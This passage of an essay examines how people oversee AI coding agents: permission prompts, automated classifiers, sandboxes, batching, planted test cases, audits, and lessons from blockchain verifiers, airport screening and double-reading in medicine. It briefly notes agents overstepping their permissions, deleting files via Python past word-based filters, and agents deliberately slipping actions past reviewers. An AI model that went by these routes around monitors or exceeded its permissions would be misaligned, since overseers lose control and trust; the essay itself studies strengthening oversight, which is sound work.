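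The developer is the best person to settle such a case. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, described earlier, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Auto mode instead encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. It might be better for the classifier to block plain dangers itself and ask the developer one short question when only consent is in doubt.

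Other harm, like that of the setup script described earlier, doesn't show in the command. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool with harmful code inside it. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. The researchers ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so the figure is better evidence about the design than about the product Anthropic sells.

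They then replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated environment that it can restore afterwards. Caper then lists the command's effects and has the same OpenAI model judge them. Harm fell to 6.9%. On a more varied set of 682 tasks, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

The list also reduced false alarms. When the model judged commands without it, it blocked 62% of the harmless versions of the same tasks, compared with 1% when it had the list. The researchers did not test whether the list would help people, but a reviewer could check a short list of changed files in seconds. Caper can't undo effects outside the environment, such as a sent message, so it has to cut off the network during the trial run.

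### How much review a reliability target needs

An organisation may prefer to start with a target and ask how many cases people must review to reach it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tried this with 16 AI systems that answered 750 questions about patient records. Each system stated how confident it was in its answer. Answers above a chosen level of confidence went through, and the rest would go to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

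R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a the share of those that are correct, and h the share of reviewed cases that the person gets right.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Reaching a target accuracy of 76% required human review of 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted when it was wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as an example of how to measure the burden of oversight.

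However, Chatrath and colleagues didn't have people review the cases. They assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, so no arrangement could be more than 90% reliable. Even with a reliability target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases, partly because the method adds a safety margin of five percentage points.

The paper also reports that reviewers would need to get 68% of cases right for the arrangement with Sonnet 5 to meet the 76% target, and 81% for the one with GPT-5.4. A screen that chooses cases well therefore makes it possible to meet the target even if tired or careless reviewers make more mistakes.

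The review shares themselves don't apply to agent actions. Every system got at least about a quarter of the answers wrong, whereas in our example only one action in a thousand is harmful. Approving every action would be 99.9% reliable by this measure, so a company would need a separate target for catching harmful actions.

### Risk tiers, sandboxes and batches

A simpler rule is to ask for approval only when an action is irreversible or costly. In the Anthropic data from the first section, 0.8% of actions were irreversible, so people would see about 80 of the 10,000. Developers seem to like this idea, since 65% of those in the survey by Wu and colleagues wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

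A tier rule can select irreversible actions for review without predicting which actions are harmful. This saves time and directs attention to the most serious mistakes. But if irreversible actions are harmful no more often than others, reviewers will still face only one harmful case in a thousand.

The rule also has to identify risky actions correctly. Some tools look for particular words in a command, but an agent that can't use the usual delete command can delete the same file with a line of Python. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 52 of its 290 reports to filters that checked the text of a command rather than its effect.

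Sandboxes can make some approvals unnecessary by limiting which files and services an agent can reach. In the same paper, 42% of the harmful incidents and demonstrated attacks affected something outside the project. A sandbox could prevent many of these, but it doesn't protect the files the agent needs for its work.

Sandboxes can also be too strict. They blocked legitimate work such as running tests or building software, and the tool then asked the user to rerun the command without protection. Repeated requests pushed users to switch the sandbox off. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious to maintain, since someone has to configure each new capability.

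Batching keeps every case but groups them into fewer reviews. If a developer reviews 50 actions together, about 5% of the batches will contain something harmful, compared with 0.1% of single actions. But the reviewer still has to find the one harmful action among the 50. By the earlier calculation, a batch is worth about 20 minutes of attention, or 24 seconds per action, the same as without batching. Batching therefore helps only if people can check 50 actions together faster than one at a time.

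Reviewers can sometimes see fewer cases, because a summary of an agent's final changes leaves out steps that cancelled each other out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer interactions with the user and matched the usual success rate of 99%. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three were held for the user's final review.

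Wu, Chen and colleagues found the same system less effective in their tests. Harm remained in 35.3% of the tasks with harmful tools, although a careful final review by a person might have caught some of it. On the more varied tasks, harm was slightly more common with the system (21.2%) than with no approval at all (19.7%). Holding back file changes doesn't help once the agent has sent a password to someone.

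Large batches are also hard to read. In the developer survey, 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. A review at the end of a run can also come long after the error. Wang and colleagues had a model trace the errors in 95 failed agent runs, and the typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Screening for such contradictions could prompt an earlier review.

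### Approval unless someone objects

A DAO can reverse the default so that a routine proposal passes unless someone objects within a set time. Members can then ignore harmless proposals, which are the majority, without holding them up. If one objection is enough to block a proposal, a single careful reader can also stop a bad one, although reading still wouldn't be worthwhile for the member in the earlier example.

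The scheme depends on having enough readers. Suppose each member reads one proposal in 500, independently of the others, and detects harm 80% of the time. The chance that someone objects to a harmful proposal is then about 80% with 1,000 members and about 15% with 100.

Cancellations after ordinary votes give only a rough idea of how often people would use such a veto. The six cancellations at Compound mentioned earlier were 5.6% of approved proposals, but some may have come from sponsors who changed their minds. Members might also object more often if silence counted as approval.

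When nobody vetoes a proposal, it may be harmless, or nobody may have looked at it. Synthetify's members had seven days to oppose the proposal that emptied its treasury, and none did. A company that let an agent act whenever nobody objected within an hour would run the same risk, so it should require a named person to review any action that could do serious harm.

### Breaks, shorter sessions and rotation

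Fewer cases also allow shorter sessions. A half-hour break raised detection among Mackworth's observers by about ten percentage points. The English mammogram readers chose their own breaks and showed no measurable decline that a break could reverse.

For permission prompts, the closest evidence is the fall in the testers' refusal rate over a session. If time on the task caused the whole decline, always having a fresh tester take over early would have raised the overall rate from 13.6% to about 17%. Out of ten equally obvious harmful actions, using fresh testers would stop about 0.3 more, while replacing the testers with auto mode would stop about 7.5 more.

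Breaks are therefore a poor substitute for a screen when people have largely stopped reading. They may help more when someone is trying to follow a live log, since the wartime radar operators got worse after 30 to 45 minutes. Mackworth's result suggests that two people could alternate every half hour. But each would have to catch up on what the agent had been doing, and neither Mackworth's experiment nor the mammogram studies measured what is lost in a handover.

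### Losing touch with normal work

The main objection to screening is that people who see only flagged cases forget what normal work looks like. They may then mistake harmless oddities for danger, or follow the flag instead of judging for themselves, which is a form of automation bias. If most flags are false, as 100 of the 108 are in the first example, reviewers may instead learn to dismiss them.

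Auto mode makes the problem worse in one respect, because developers get so little practice at reviewing. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. When the classifier passes a case to the developer after three blocks in a row, the developer may not have looked at a command for hours. Anthropic's published tests compare auto mode with people who answer every prompt, so they don't show how well people judge the few cases that reach them in auto mode.

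One remedy is to mix in a random sample of unflagged cases. Adding 108 of them to the 108 flagged cases would double the work to about seven hours and lower the share of harmful cases to 3.7%. Reviewers would regularly see normal actions and could not assume that the screen had flagged every case. This works only if the flag is hidden until they have decided, since otherwise they could skip the unflagged half.

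The extra cases would rarely include a harmful action. Only two of the 9,892 unflagged actions are harmful, so a random sample of 108 would include at least one about 2% of the time. Reviewers would have to read about 2,900 unflagged actions, which would take 97 hours, to have an even chance of seeing at least one.

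## Do random audits and planted test cases keep reviewers alert?

A company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention, without waiting for real harm, by re-examining a random sample of their decisions or adding known bad cases to the ones they review. Planted cases would also give reviewers something to find among the actions that an automated screen leaves unflagged, where real harm is very rare.

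### What each check adds to the reviewer's calculation

In the original example, a close look costs the reviewer $2 and returns 40 cents on average, so audits or planted test cases have to add at least $1.60 per case to make a close look worthwhile.

Suppose an auditor re-examines 5% of approved cases and the reviewer loses $100 for every fault the auditor finds. Suppose also that one case in a thousand is harmful and that a close look would catch 80% of those. Looking closely then saves the reviewer an average of 0.4 cents per case (0.001 × 0.8 × 0.05 × $100). The penalty would have to be $40,000 to make up the missing $1.60, even if the auditor caught every fault in the cases re-examined.

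The results would also do little to distinguish careless reviewers from careful ones. If a reviewer approves 10,000 cases without looking, and ten are harmful, a 5% audit has a 60% chance of missing all ten. If a careful reviewer lets only two harmful cases through, the chance of missing both is 90%. The auditor has to read 500 cases to find at most one or two faults, and may be tempted to stop looking too.

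An auditor can instead look for evidence that the reviewer did the work. Skipped reviews are common and can occur on harmless cases too, so an auditor can catch them even when harmful cases are rare. If a reviewer who skips a case has a 5% chance of losing $100, skipping costs $5 on average, which is more than the $2 of work it saves.

That figure assumes a perfect auditor. Let a be the share of cases audited, F the penalty, x the chance that the auditor recognises a skipped review and y the chance that the auditor wrongly accuses someone who did look. Looking pays if

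p × d × V + a × (x − y) × F > c

With a 5% audit rate and a $100 penalty, an auditor's chance of flagging a skipped review has to be at least 32 percentage points higher than their chance of wrongly flagging a careful one. An auditor who recognises half of the skipped reviews and wrongly accuses one careful reviewer in ten is good enough, because the gap is 40 points. But if the only evidence of a review is a written summary that a language model can produce in seconds, the auditor may be no more likely to flag a skipped review than a careful one, and then no penalty would help.

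Planted cases raise the chance that there is something to find. If t is the planted share of the stream, and catching a planted case is worth as much to the reviewer as catching a real one, looking pays if

(p + t) × d × V > c

When 0.4% of cases are planted, the left side is 0.005 × 0.8 × $500 = $2, so the reviewer breaks even. Planting slightly more cases would make looking worthwhile.

| Check | Average gain it adds per case | Total return on a $2 look |
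|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0.40 |
| 5% audit for missed faults, $100 penalty | $0.004 | $0.40 |
| 5% audit for effort, $100 penalty, perfect auditor | $5.00 | $5.40 |
| Planted cases in 0.4% of the stream, $500 per catch | $1.60 | $2.00 |

Someone has to pay the $500, because catching a planted case prevents no damage. This costs an average of $1.60 per case, the same as the earlier $2,000 bonus for real catches, but the reviewer now catches something about every 250 cases, or a little over a working day, instead of every six days. The employer also knows which planted cases the reviewer misses, so it can pay $250 for a catch and deduct $250 for a miss. This gives the same incentive and lowers the average payment to a careful reviewer to 60 cents per case.

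Planted cases should also make reviewers object more readily. At the most accurate threshold for objecting, the close readers in the first section caught about three in ten real harmful actions, with about one false alarm per 10,000 cases. If planted cases raise the share of harmful-looking cases to 0.5% and reviewers can't tell them from real ones, the most accurate threshold is lower. Reviewers using it would catch nearly five in ten real harmful actions, with about six false alarms per 10,000 cases.

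### Weapons that are not in the bag

Airports have the longest experience with planted cases. In threat image projection, software occasionally adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener has to report it like any other weapon. The system then reveals that the weapon was a projection and records whether the screener caught it.

Regulations in many countries require threat image projection, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Airports also use the scores to identify officers who detect too few threats.

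Better scores don't necessarily mean that screeners find more real weapons. Some projected images look unrealistic because of visual artifacts or implausible scenes, and Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that this could make the method less effective. Screeners may also come to recognise the stored images. Nobody knows how many real weapons pass through a checkpoint, so airports have no true detection rate to compare with the scores.

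Covert tests come closer, because the tester carries a physical object through the checkpoint. In 2015, undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security reportedly got mock explosives or banned weapons past officers in 67 of 70 attempts. With so few attempts, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 88% to 99%. Press reports put the failure rate in another round in 2017 at around 80%, but the department kept the exact results classified.

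American checkpoints had used projected images for years by then, so the images had not made checkpoints secure. But the covert tests can't show whether projection helps, because they did not compare checkpoints with and without it. They also covered more than X-ray images. In one 2015 test, an officer patted down an investigator and missed a fake explosive taped to the investigator's back, a mistake that practice with images of bags could hardly have prevented.

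### Short bursts of frequent targets

Planting a few cases may do little to reduce the prevalence effect. Even if harmful-looking cases made up 0.5% of the stream, they would still be rarer than the targets that people missed 30% of the time in the picture search described earlier.

Wolfe and colleagues (2007) interrupted a long search for rare targets with the bursts mentioned earlier, short retraining periods in which targets were frequent and people learned after each answer whether they were right. When targets became rare again, people kept the lower threshold they had adopted in the bursts, even though they no longer received feedback.

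The gain in detection lasted through the stretch that followed, but only within a laboratory session. This doesn't show that a burst on Monday morning would still help that afternoon, let alone on Friday. The lack of feedback may also have helped the gain last, because people weren't repeatedly told that there had been no target. A developer who approves a prompt usually gets a kind of feedback from seeing the agent carry on without trouble, and so could return to the old threshold sooner.

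A burst of 20 cases, half of them harmful, would take 40 minutes at two minutes each, a tenth of the time the reviewer in the example would spend on 200 prompts a day. Reviewers would know the burst was practice, so it wouldn't give them a financial reason to look closely afterwards. A burst is therefore better for reviewers who are trying to detect harm but object too rarely, while hidden planted cases are better for those who have stopped trying.

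### The verifier's dilemma

Blockchain designers have studied what happens when reviewers have little incentive to check, because they often can't assume that anyone checks out of duty. On blockchains such as Bitcoin, computers called miners race to add the next batch of transactions. The winner earns a reward, and the others are supposed to check the winner's batch for free. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, explain that miners will do this if checking takes almost no time. If it takes longer, a miner who checks falls behind in the next race, while one who doesn't may build on an invalid batch. They blame this problem, known as the verifier's dilemma, for a split in the Bitcoin network in July 2015.

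The dilemma is sharper in optimistic rollups, networks that process transactions separately and post only the results to a main blockchain. The main blockchain accepts a result unless someone challenges it in time. On Arbitrum's main network, checkers called validators post results about every hour, and anyone has about seven days to dispute one, according to Arbitrum's *BoLD economics of disputes*. One honest checker is enough to stop a false result. But a checker who earns money only by finding false results loses money every hour that nobody posts one.

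*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) shows that the problem exists even with one checker, who has no colleague to rely on. In its model, the checker can also challenge a result without examining it, but pays a penalty if the challenge is wrong. In a forum post titled *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, the poster summed up an argument by Felten, a computer scientist: "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police."

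*Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) models one party who posts results and another who checks them. In equilibrium, both choose at random how to act. The poster cheats with probability c/(R + L), where c is the cost of a check, R is the checker's reward for catching a false result, and L is the checker's loss if it misses one. The checker checks the result with probability U/(R + U), where U is what the poster would gain from a successful fraud.

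In the model, a larger reward for catching fraud makes the checker look less often, because the poster pays the reward as a penalty. A larger penalty deters fraud, which leaves the checker less to find. With $1 billion to steal, the checker looks 99.9% of the time if the reward is $1 million, but only 91% of the time if it is $100 million. The result wouldn't apply to a coding agent that makes honest mistakes, because its mistakes don't depend on the reviewer's bonus. It could apply to an agent, or a person directing one, deliberately trying to get something past the reviewer.

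In the model, the checker will always look if false results appear more often than c/(R + L). No poster trying to make money would keep posting false results that often, but Mamageishvili and Felten point out that the system's designer could plant them. In their numerical example, a check costs $1, the reward is $1 million and the loss is $100,000, so one false result in 1.1 million would be enough, or about one every 125 years at one result an hour.

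An operator might well leave checking software running for a tiny chance of a large reward, but a person is very unlikely to keep reading carefully for a test that will probably not come in their lifetime. The rule describes what checkers should do if they weigh such chances correctly, whereas people looking for rare targets seem to respond to how often they actually see one.

### Truebit's forced errors

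Truebit is a system for buying computation from strangers over the Ethereum blockchain. Its designers, Teutsch and Reitwießner, considered paying people to check results and rejected it, because the payment gives no reason to check properly. They also rejected a plain bounty for errors, because few people would look unless they expected errors to exist. They therefore proposed to offer a bounty and make some errors on purpose. Their protocol has five steps:

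1. A customer posts a task and pays for the answer, plus a tax that funds rewards for checkers.
2. The system chooses one solver by lottery. The solver prepares a right answer and a wrong one, and publishes a digital fingerprint of each. The fingerprints commit the solver to both answers without revealing them.
3. A number from the next block on the blockchain, combined with a secret number the solver committed to earlier, determines whether this task gets a forced error. On average, one task in 1,000 does. The solver submits the wrong answer if so, and the right one otherwise.
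4. Verifiers work out the answer themselves and decide whether to challenge the solver's. They can't yet know whether the solver had to submit a wrong one.
5. If someone challenges, the solver reveals the secret number. If it proves a forced error, the solver hands over the right answer and the verifier wins a jackpot. Otherwise, the two sides narrow their dispute to a single step of the computation, which the blockchain can check cheaply.

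With one forced error per 1,000 tasks, the jackpot must be at least 1,000 times the cost of a check, or $2,000 for the two-minute review in the example. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that the tax would have to be 5 to 50 times the cost of the task itself.

One difficulty is stopping people from abusing the jackpot. Each additional challenge to the same error halves what every challenger receives, so nobody gains by claiming twice under different names. But an attacker could challenge a forced error a hundred times, leaving other verifiers almost nothing and driving them away. Once they had stopped checking, the attacker could submit a false answer. Teutsch and Reitwießner hoped to prevent this by having verifiers choose tasks at random, so that an attacker could not predict which tasks they would ignore.

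Teutsch, Mäkelä and Bakshi (2019), in *Bootstrapping a stable computation token*, describe another attack, in which a customer submits a series of tasks that nobody else has the data to check, each twice as large as the last. Larger tasks carry larger jackpots, so when a forced error appears, the customer wins back more than the whole series cost. This would be a poor plan at one forced error per 1,000 tasks, because the customer would have only a 2% chance of a forced error within 20 tasks, and the twentieth would cost about 500,000 times as much as the first. The attack becomes more practical if forced errors are more frequent.

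Forced errors also make a checker's income unpredictable. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (Koch and Reitwießner, 2018) cites psychological research suggesting that people usually prefer a reliable reward to a risky one that is worth more on average. Koch and Reitwießner, one of whom had co-invented forced errors less than a year earlier, proposed replacing them with a system that chooses at least two solvers at random, splits the fee between them, and requires each to prove that they did the computation separately.

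Truebit launched on Ethereum, but apparently without relying on forced errors. Truebit's *Glossary* describes a verifier tax that all verifiers of a task share equally, and does not mention forced errors or jackpots. Truebit's *Overview* calls this version a first-generation protocol and says the company is testing a successor. So although Truebit has had users, it provides no evidence about whether forced errors keep checkers alert.

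Truebit's forced errors would have tested only its customers' computations. In January 2026, attackers took about $26.6 million by buying Truebit's own tokens at a steep discount through a five-year-old contract, according to The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026). Planted cases can keep reviewers alert to the cases they are given, but not to a fault in something nobody has asked them to review.

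### Attention challenges

Mamageishvili and Felten also designed a check that needs no false results. It tests whether the checker has worked out the answer, even when the answer is right:

1. The party posting a result publishes a challenge containing a random value in coded form, but holds back the result.
2. Each checker computes the result, then combines it with the coded value and a private key to produce a number.
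3. If the number is below a set limit, the checker has to post a short response. Otherwise, the checker has to stay silent. Someone who hasn't computed the result can't tell which to do.
4. After the deadline, the poster reveals the result and can prove which checkers responded wrongly. They lose their deposits. The poster receives half of this money and the system destroys the rest, so that a poster has less to gain from trapping people.

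Let s be the share of results that require a response, G the payment for a correct response after expenses, L the deposit at risk, and c the cost of a check. Checking pays if s × (G + L) > c. If a check costs $2, a correct response earns nothing and the deposit is $100, checking pays only if the checker expects more than 2% of results to require a response. This is the effort audit from the start of the section with a nearly perfect auditor.

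However, a checker who pays $2 per check and can only lose money would do better to leave. Mamageishvili and Felten therefore also require the average payment to cover the cost of checking and what the deposit could have earned elsewhere. For an employer, this means penalties for skipped reviews can't replace pay for the time careful reviews take.

*Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) develops a simpler version. A rollup already publishes a single fingerprint of all its accounts, made by combining two other fingerprints. In Lee's test, the software occasionally picks a checker at random and requires them to supply those two fingerprints before a deadline. A checker who has processed all the transactions will have them. A checker who doesn't answer pays a penalty, and a wrong answer starts a dispute, since either the checker or the poster must have made a mistake. By Lee's calculations, penalties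 under $1,000 and tests on fewer than 1% of results can be enough to keep every checker attentive.

The two fingerprints are the same for everyone, so an idle checker could copy them from a friend who did the work. Koch and Reitwießner tried to prevent this by mixing a secret into each person's record of the computation. The friend would need the idle checker's secret to produce a valid record for them, and anyone who learns a secret can claim half of its owner's deposit.

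Rollups do not seem to have adopted attention challenges. Lee wrote in June 2025 that current systems had no mechanism to make sure checkers were paying attention. Mamageishvili and Felten, who worked for the company that develops Arbitrum's software, acknowledged that protocol designers usually don't want to add new functions. The evidence for these tests therefore consists of calculations about rational checkers.

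The idea could still be useful for people. For example, after a developer approves the Python setup script from the first section, the tool could occasionally ask which outside server the script contacts. This would work even with a harmless script, since anyone who had read it could answer. The question has to come after the approval, or the developer will read only the scripts that come with a question.

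A correct answer would show that the developer had looked, but not that they would have recognised harm. Participants in the Python experiment described earlier nearly always did extra checks but still missed most of the silent faults. Many would probably have passed a test of effort. Planted cases test the whole task, including whether the reviewer recognises the problem and is willing to say no.

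### Estimating a miss rate

Planted cases are also the most direct way to measure how often a reviewer misses problems, because the employer knows the right answer to each one. Suppose a reviewer misses 3 of 60 planted cases. The best estimate of the miss rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. Even a reviewer who caught all 60 could have a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

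At 200 prompts a day, with 0.4% of them planted, a reviewer sees 60 planted cases in 75 working days. Sixty real harmful cases would take 300 working days to arrive, and someone would still have to identify them. A company that needs an answer sooner can pool its reviewers' results. Ten reviewers would see 600 planted cases in the same 75 days. If they missed 30, the interval for the miss rate would narrow to roughly 3% to 7%, provided the reviewers were similar.

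Comparing individuals is much harder. If one reviewer misses 3 of 60 planted cases and another misses 9, they may still be equally good, since a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. A manager should be slow to discipline anyone on such numbers. Anthropic's paid testers are also hard to judge individually, because each saw only one planted command. Their overall refusal rate is fairly precise, at about 12% to 16%, but one answer is very little evidence about any particular tester.

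The employer should count false alarms on ordinary cases as well. Someone who rejects everything will catch every planted case.

The interval covers only the uncertainty from the small number of cases. It doesn't account for planted cases being easier or harder to catch than real ones, which may matter more. If half of the planted cases are obvious fakes that the reviewer always catches, and the reviewer misses 40% of the rest, the measured miss rate is 20%. The miss rate for real harm could still be 40%, however many cases the employer plants.

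### No trial with AI reviewers

No published trial appears to have tested whether regular planted cases or random audits keep people alert when they review AI agents' actions or code. Anthropic's test used only one planted command per session and didn't compare testers who expected such commands with testers who didn't. Participants did better in the second round of the Python experiment, which may be because feedback on known faults helped them, but may also be because they had practiced.

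Researchers have recommended more measures than they have tested. Besides the audits of long approval runs mentioned earlier, Yu and colleagues suggest limiting how many of the agents' changes any one person reviews, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside the defects found later, but they tested none of these measures. Gaube and colleagues propose a framework for organising oversight and give the example of a senior radiologist who audits colleagues' AI-assisted diagnoses, but they did not test whether such audits work.

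### What can go wrong with planted cases

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted commands if, for example, they always mention the same server or arrive just after lunch. Riz à Porta and colleagues had screeners rate a representative sample of projected images for artifacts. A company could similarly ask people outside the review team to pick out the planted commands from a mixture of planted and real harmful ones. If they can do so reliably, the planted commands need to be made more like the real ones.

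Real incidents make the most convincing planted cases, but there aren't many. Anthropic's 52 examples of its agent overstepping would last one reviewer 65 working days at the rate above. Reviewers also talk to each other, so a case used on one may soon be familiar to all of them. An employer would have to keep writing new variants, probably with a language model's help, and checking that they are realistic.

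People may also resent being tested in secret. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the volunteers who maintain the core of the Linux operating system, without asking them first. When the maintainers found out, they banned the university from contributing. Employees are in a different position from volunteers, but they may also see hidden tests as a trap. Telling them in advance that planted cases exist, and roughly how often they appear, doesn't weaken the incentive calculated above, which works only if reviewers expect the cases. It would probably also help to start with feedback and rewards, and to penalize only a consistent pattern of misses.

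A reviewer could mistake a real alarm for a test. If planted cases make up 0.4% of the stream and real harm 0.1%, four out of five cases that look harmful are planted, so a reviewer who finds one has good reason to think it is only a test. Truebit's protocol suggests revealing whether an error is planted only after the checker has committed to a challenge. A permission prompt can work the same way, since refusing it stops the action whether or not the danger is real. The risk is greater when a real discovery requires urgent work, such as shutting down an agent's access, so the system should then tell the reviewer immediately after the refusal that the case was real.

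Someone caught doing harm could also claim it was only a test. Truebit's solvers can't falsely claim this, because their secret number, fixed in advance, proves whether an error was forced. A company can get similar protection by recording every planted case beforehand in a register that neither the reviewers nor the people who submit work can change.

Finally, a planted test case must not cause damage if a reviewer misses it. A projected gun can't hurt anyone, and Anthropic's planted command could not run. A code change with a planted bug is riskier, because it could reach users if a reviewer approved it while the person who planted it was away. The tool that plants the change should also block its release automatically.

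Even a planted error that someone catches can be costly. Mamageishvili and Felten suppose that a false result costs a rollup about 1% of the money it holds, because the dispute delays everyone's transactions. For a rollup holding $1 billion, that is $10 million per planted error. Similarly, a convincing malicious proposal planted in a DAO could frighten members into selling their tokens before anyone explained that it was a test. Asking a few voters what a real proposal's code does would be safer.

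## How can reviewers stay independent of the AI and of each other?

A company that doubts one reviewer can add a second, but this doubles the work and helps less if both tend to miss the same cases. If each misses 20% of harmful cases and their misses are independent, only 4% will get past both. If the second reviewer misses 60% of the cases the first one missed, 12% will.

Two reviewers can miss the same cases even if they never meet, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose a third of harmful cases are hard, and each reviewer misses 60% of those and none of the rest. Each then misses 20% of all harmful cases, and both miss 36% of the hard ones, or 12% of all harmful cases.

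Shared information has a similar effect. If two people approve the Python setup script from the first section after reading only the same one-line prompt, neither has seen the script's code. A third person who read only that prompt wouldn't see the code either.

Reviewers also affect each other. A second reviewer may copy the first one's verdict, or both may try less hard because each expects the other to look closely. In the original example, a close look returned 40 cents on average. If a colleague will catch 80% of harmful cases anyway, and the reviewer cares only about stopping harm that the colleague would miss, the return falls to 8 cents. Two independent reviewers who relax until each misses 45% of harmful cases are together no better than one who misses 20%.

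### Second readings of mammograms

At some of the English screening centres described earlier, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second, and at others it showed it. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used this difference to study 1,119,191 women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see the decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, the second recalled about 2.3% of women either way.

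Second readers therefore seem to have followed a colleague who flagged a case, but not one who cleared it. Readers expect to clear 19 women in 20, so seeing that a colleague has done so adds little information. This is mildly encouraging for AI review, where the main worry is that reviewers will copy an approval.

Hiding the decision made no clear difference to how many cancers the centres found (0.88% of women at centres that hid it, 0.86% at centres that didn't). Centres that hid the decision recalled slightly fewer women, but their first readers, who had nobody to copy, also recalled fewer, so at least part of the gap came from other differences between the centres.

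Cooper and colleagues also describe a Dutch study in which hiding the first decision raised the share of cancers caught from 76% to 83%, but also led to more biopsies of women without cancer. The Dutch readings had no arbitration, whereas in England a third reader or a group settled every disagreement. How a service handles disagreement may matter as much as whether it hides the first decision.

Judging by the English counts, two readers also seem to miss many of the same cancers. In the readings with hidden decisions, first readers flagged 3,066 of the 3,355 cancers found, and second readers flagged 3,226. If their misses were independent, the pair would be expected to miss fewer than 1% of cancers. The Dutch pairs missed 17% even with hidden decisions. The two services differ, and some of the cancers the Dutch pairs missed were probably invisible at screening, but a second reader can't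 catch those either.

A colleague's experience can also influence whether a reviewer agrees with them. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 Scottish cases in which second readers could choose to look at the first opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves, and less often with less experienced ones. Pairs that agreed more did not find fewer cancers, but with 712 cancers spread over 81 pairs, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

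### Pairs in the laboratory

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, randomly assigned people to search blurred images for a letter E, either alone or in pairs. One image in ten contained an E. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs whose members couldn't see each other's marks found 71% between them. Based on the two inspectors' individual detection rates, they would have found about 73% if their misses had been independent, so their misses were close to independent.

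In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a partner. The marks were correct and complete for the first three quarters of the session, then stopped, although targets kept appearing. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, and raised far fewer false alarms. But in the last quarter they found 34% of the targets, about the same as people working alone (36%). Combining their results with the first inspectors' gave a detection rate of 67%.

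Seeing the first verdict did little measurable harm in this experiment, though with groups of only about 20 people it could have missed a moderate effect. But in earlier studies that Cymek reviews, second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's verdicts checked much less when they had other tasks to do at the same time. In one simulated chemical plant, two people monitoring together checked no more of the automated decisions than one person did alone. A developer who answers prompts in the middle of other work is more like the people in these studies than like someone whose only task is to search for letters.

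### A second signature on medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines. In an independent check, each nurse verifies the drug and dose separately. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second. In a study by Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021), *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did 3,296 primed checks and 36 independent ones, and skipped or did not finish the rest.

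Mandatory double-checks were not clearly linked to fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Nearly all of them were primed, so this is weak evidence about what independent checks would achieve. They were also slow, taking 6.4 minutes each. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked voluntarily (odds ratio 0.71). Nurses may look harder when they choose to check, or they may have chosen to check on calmer shifts, when they had time and errors were rarer anyway.

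*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that two checks are better than one. Only three of the studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

Nurses skip the independent part of a check for reasons that resemble the reviewer's private calculation. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a nurse who had given the same dose for three shifts said "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) also cite heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse, and note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation.

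Unlike a hospital policy, approval software can withhold the first verdict until the second reviewer has decided. Colleagues could still talk to each other, which is also a weakness of the three separate reviews that DFINITY requires from its large teams.

### More guards, less security?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure, because guards may leave the work to each other and any new guard could be secretly helping the attackers.

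Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect each other but showed that the result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. In Sagan's example of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead reduced it by 15% or 5% of its current value with each added guard. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

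| Number of guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard reduces effectiveness by 15% | Each extra guard reduces effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
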